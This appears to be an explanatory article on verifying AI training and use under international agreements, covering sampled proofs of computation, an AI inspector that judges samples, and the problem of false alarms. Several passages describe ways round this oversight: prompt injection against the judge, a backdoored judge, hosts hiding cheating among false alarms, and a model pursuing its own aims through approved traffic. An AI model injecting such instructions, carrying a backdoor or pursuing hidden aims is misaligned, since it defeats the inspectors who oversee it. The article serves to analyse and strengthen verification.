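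Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving a training run was computed as claimed would multiply its cost by about 500,000. A $100 million run would then cost $50 trillion. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues attribute the problem to two features of existing proof systems. These systems try to prove every operation, and they use exact whole numbers. AI chips round fractions, so the systems prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed.

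A proposed alternative is to prove only samples of the real calculation. Before training, the host publishes hashes of its training plan, data and starting weights. During training, it publishes hashes of intermediate results, while taps record hashes of the messages between machines. The inspector later picks a training step and some of the numbers in it. The host repeats that step on ordinary chips, then proves that the chosen numbers match the published hashes and follow from the declared calculation, including the way the chips rounded them.

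If at least 1% of the numbers in a step are wrong, checking a random sample of 4,605 has only about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of missing the problem. Sampling gives little protection against a change to just a few numbers.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the host's overhead would be 2% to 10% of the cost of training, mostly from making the computation exactly repeatable. They think a usable proof of concept could be ready in about three years, compared with six to ten years for specially designed chips.

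These are targets for a system that does not exist yet, and the paper lists 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the step in which training works out how to correct each weight. According to the paper, nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of this step for a model with even a million parameters. The paper also describes VeriLoRA, a system that proved one step of a light form of fine-tuning on a 13-billion-parameter model, so the claim presumably refers to full training. A fundamental obstacle to proving backpropagation would mean redesigning the method.

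The proposal also leaves out training across several data centres, reinforcement learning, and models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Many leading models now depend on the last two, so the easiest case to prove is not typical.

### An AI that judges the samples

Repeating a calculation can show that an approved model produced an answer, but not whether the answer helped somebody make a weapon. Cankaya expects an AI "inspector agent" to judge that inside the sealed facility, because people could not read so many samples and the host would not want them to.

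Hausenloy and Li built an early AI system for this kind of checking from Anthropic's Claude. It used power use, memory, temperature and similar readings to infer whether the chips were training a model or running one, and how big the model was. It also reported its confidence and the readings it relied on. In another early design, called Agentic Witnessing, an AI auditor reads private files and can give only four answers ("true", "false", "unsure" or "error"), so each reply reveals at most two bits of information.

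That protects secrecy, but the inspector can't see the evidence behind the answer, as with a light on a warhead detector. The judge might have a hidden flaw or backdoor. The host could also insert instructions into the traffic telling the judge to treat a forbidden request as harmless, an attack known as prompt injection.

Cankaya's design requires the outputs of the separate computers to match exactly before anything leaves the facility. If each side brought its own AI judge, the judges would often disagree about borderline cases. If all the computers ran the same judge, their outputs would match even when the judge was wrong. So the design protects both sides from rigged hardware but still needs a judge that both accept.

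The host's records remain available, so inspectors can recheck old samples with better software. A host that deceives today's software must therefore also deceive later software. This is an advantage over warhead inspection, which inspectors cannot repeat after workers have taken the warhead apart.

False alarms are the harder problem because they can hide cheating, as they can in warhead checks. If the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of 10,000 daily samples, inspectors get about ten false alarms a day. A host that makes 0.01% of its work illicit would add only about one more alarm. Two LessWrong readers raised this objection, and one argued that a cheating host could rely on inspectors learning to ignore anomalies after repeated false alarms.

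This undermines one of Cankaya's main arguments, that a host which wants to stay hidden will not risk being caught even once. That risk deters a host only if an alarm would be convincing. For the strictest rules, such as running only approved models, repeating the calculation should produce convincing alarms. Checking rules about what people use a model for depends on the judge, and would need a person to review flagged samples, which would expose some of the host's private data.

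### What is still missing

Cankaya leaves many questions for other specialists and calls the paper's analysis of possible attacks under-developed. The paper does not settle how much cheating would matter, how to install and power the devices securely, or where the inspector's end of the connection should be. The parties would also have to agree on how much traffic goes into each hash and how much leakage they would accept from faults. Some components don't exist yet, including a gateway with its functions fixed in hardware. *If you can't trust, then verify*, a simplified introduction to the scheme, warns at Cankaya's request that many pieces still need extensive work.

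The largest gap may be how to handle a failed check. A mismatch could come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. Cankaya wants a procedure that reveals data in stages until the two sides can identify the cause, but treats the details as partly political and leaves them out. Without one, a host could dismiss real violations as malfunctions, or an inspector could treat every error as cheating.

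The design also covers only declared data centres, so it depends on the chip counts. Training across several sites is another weak point, because the links between sites carry enormous amounts of data and are hard to guard. Cankaya suggests sampling those links at random, and expects future data centres to be large enough to make such training unnecessary. That expectation seems optimistic if a host has a reason to spread its chips out.

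Another reader asked what would happen if the host obeyed the rules but its AI model did not. A model could pursue its own aims through approved traffic, and the hashes and repeated calculations would still match. The threat of getting caught might not deter it, because the design relies on the opponent caring about the consequences for a government.

Cankaya would verify the use of models first, and rely on audits of finished models until methods for verifying training are ready. This order is more practical because exact repetition already works better for checking use than for checking training. But an audit can only test what a finished model does, and the reader who objected to false alarms expects audit results to be the most ambiguous.
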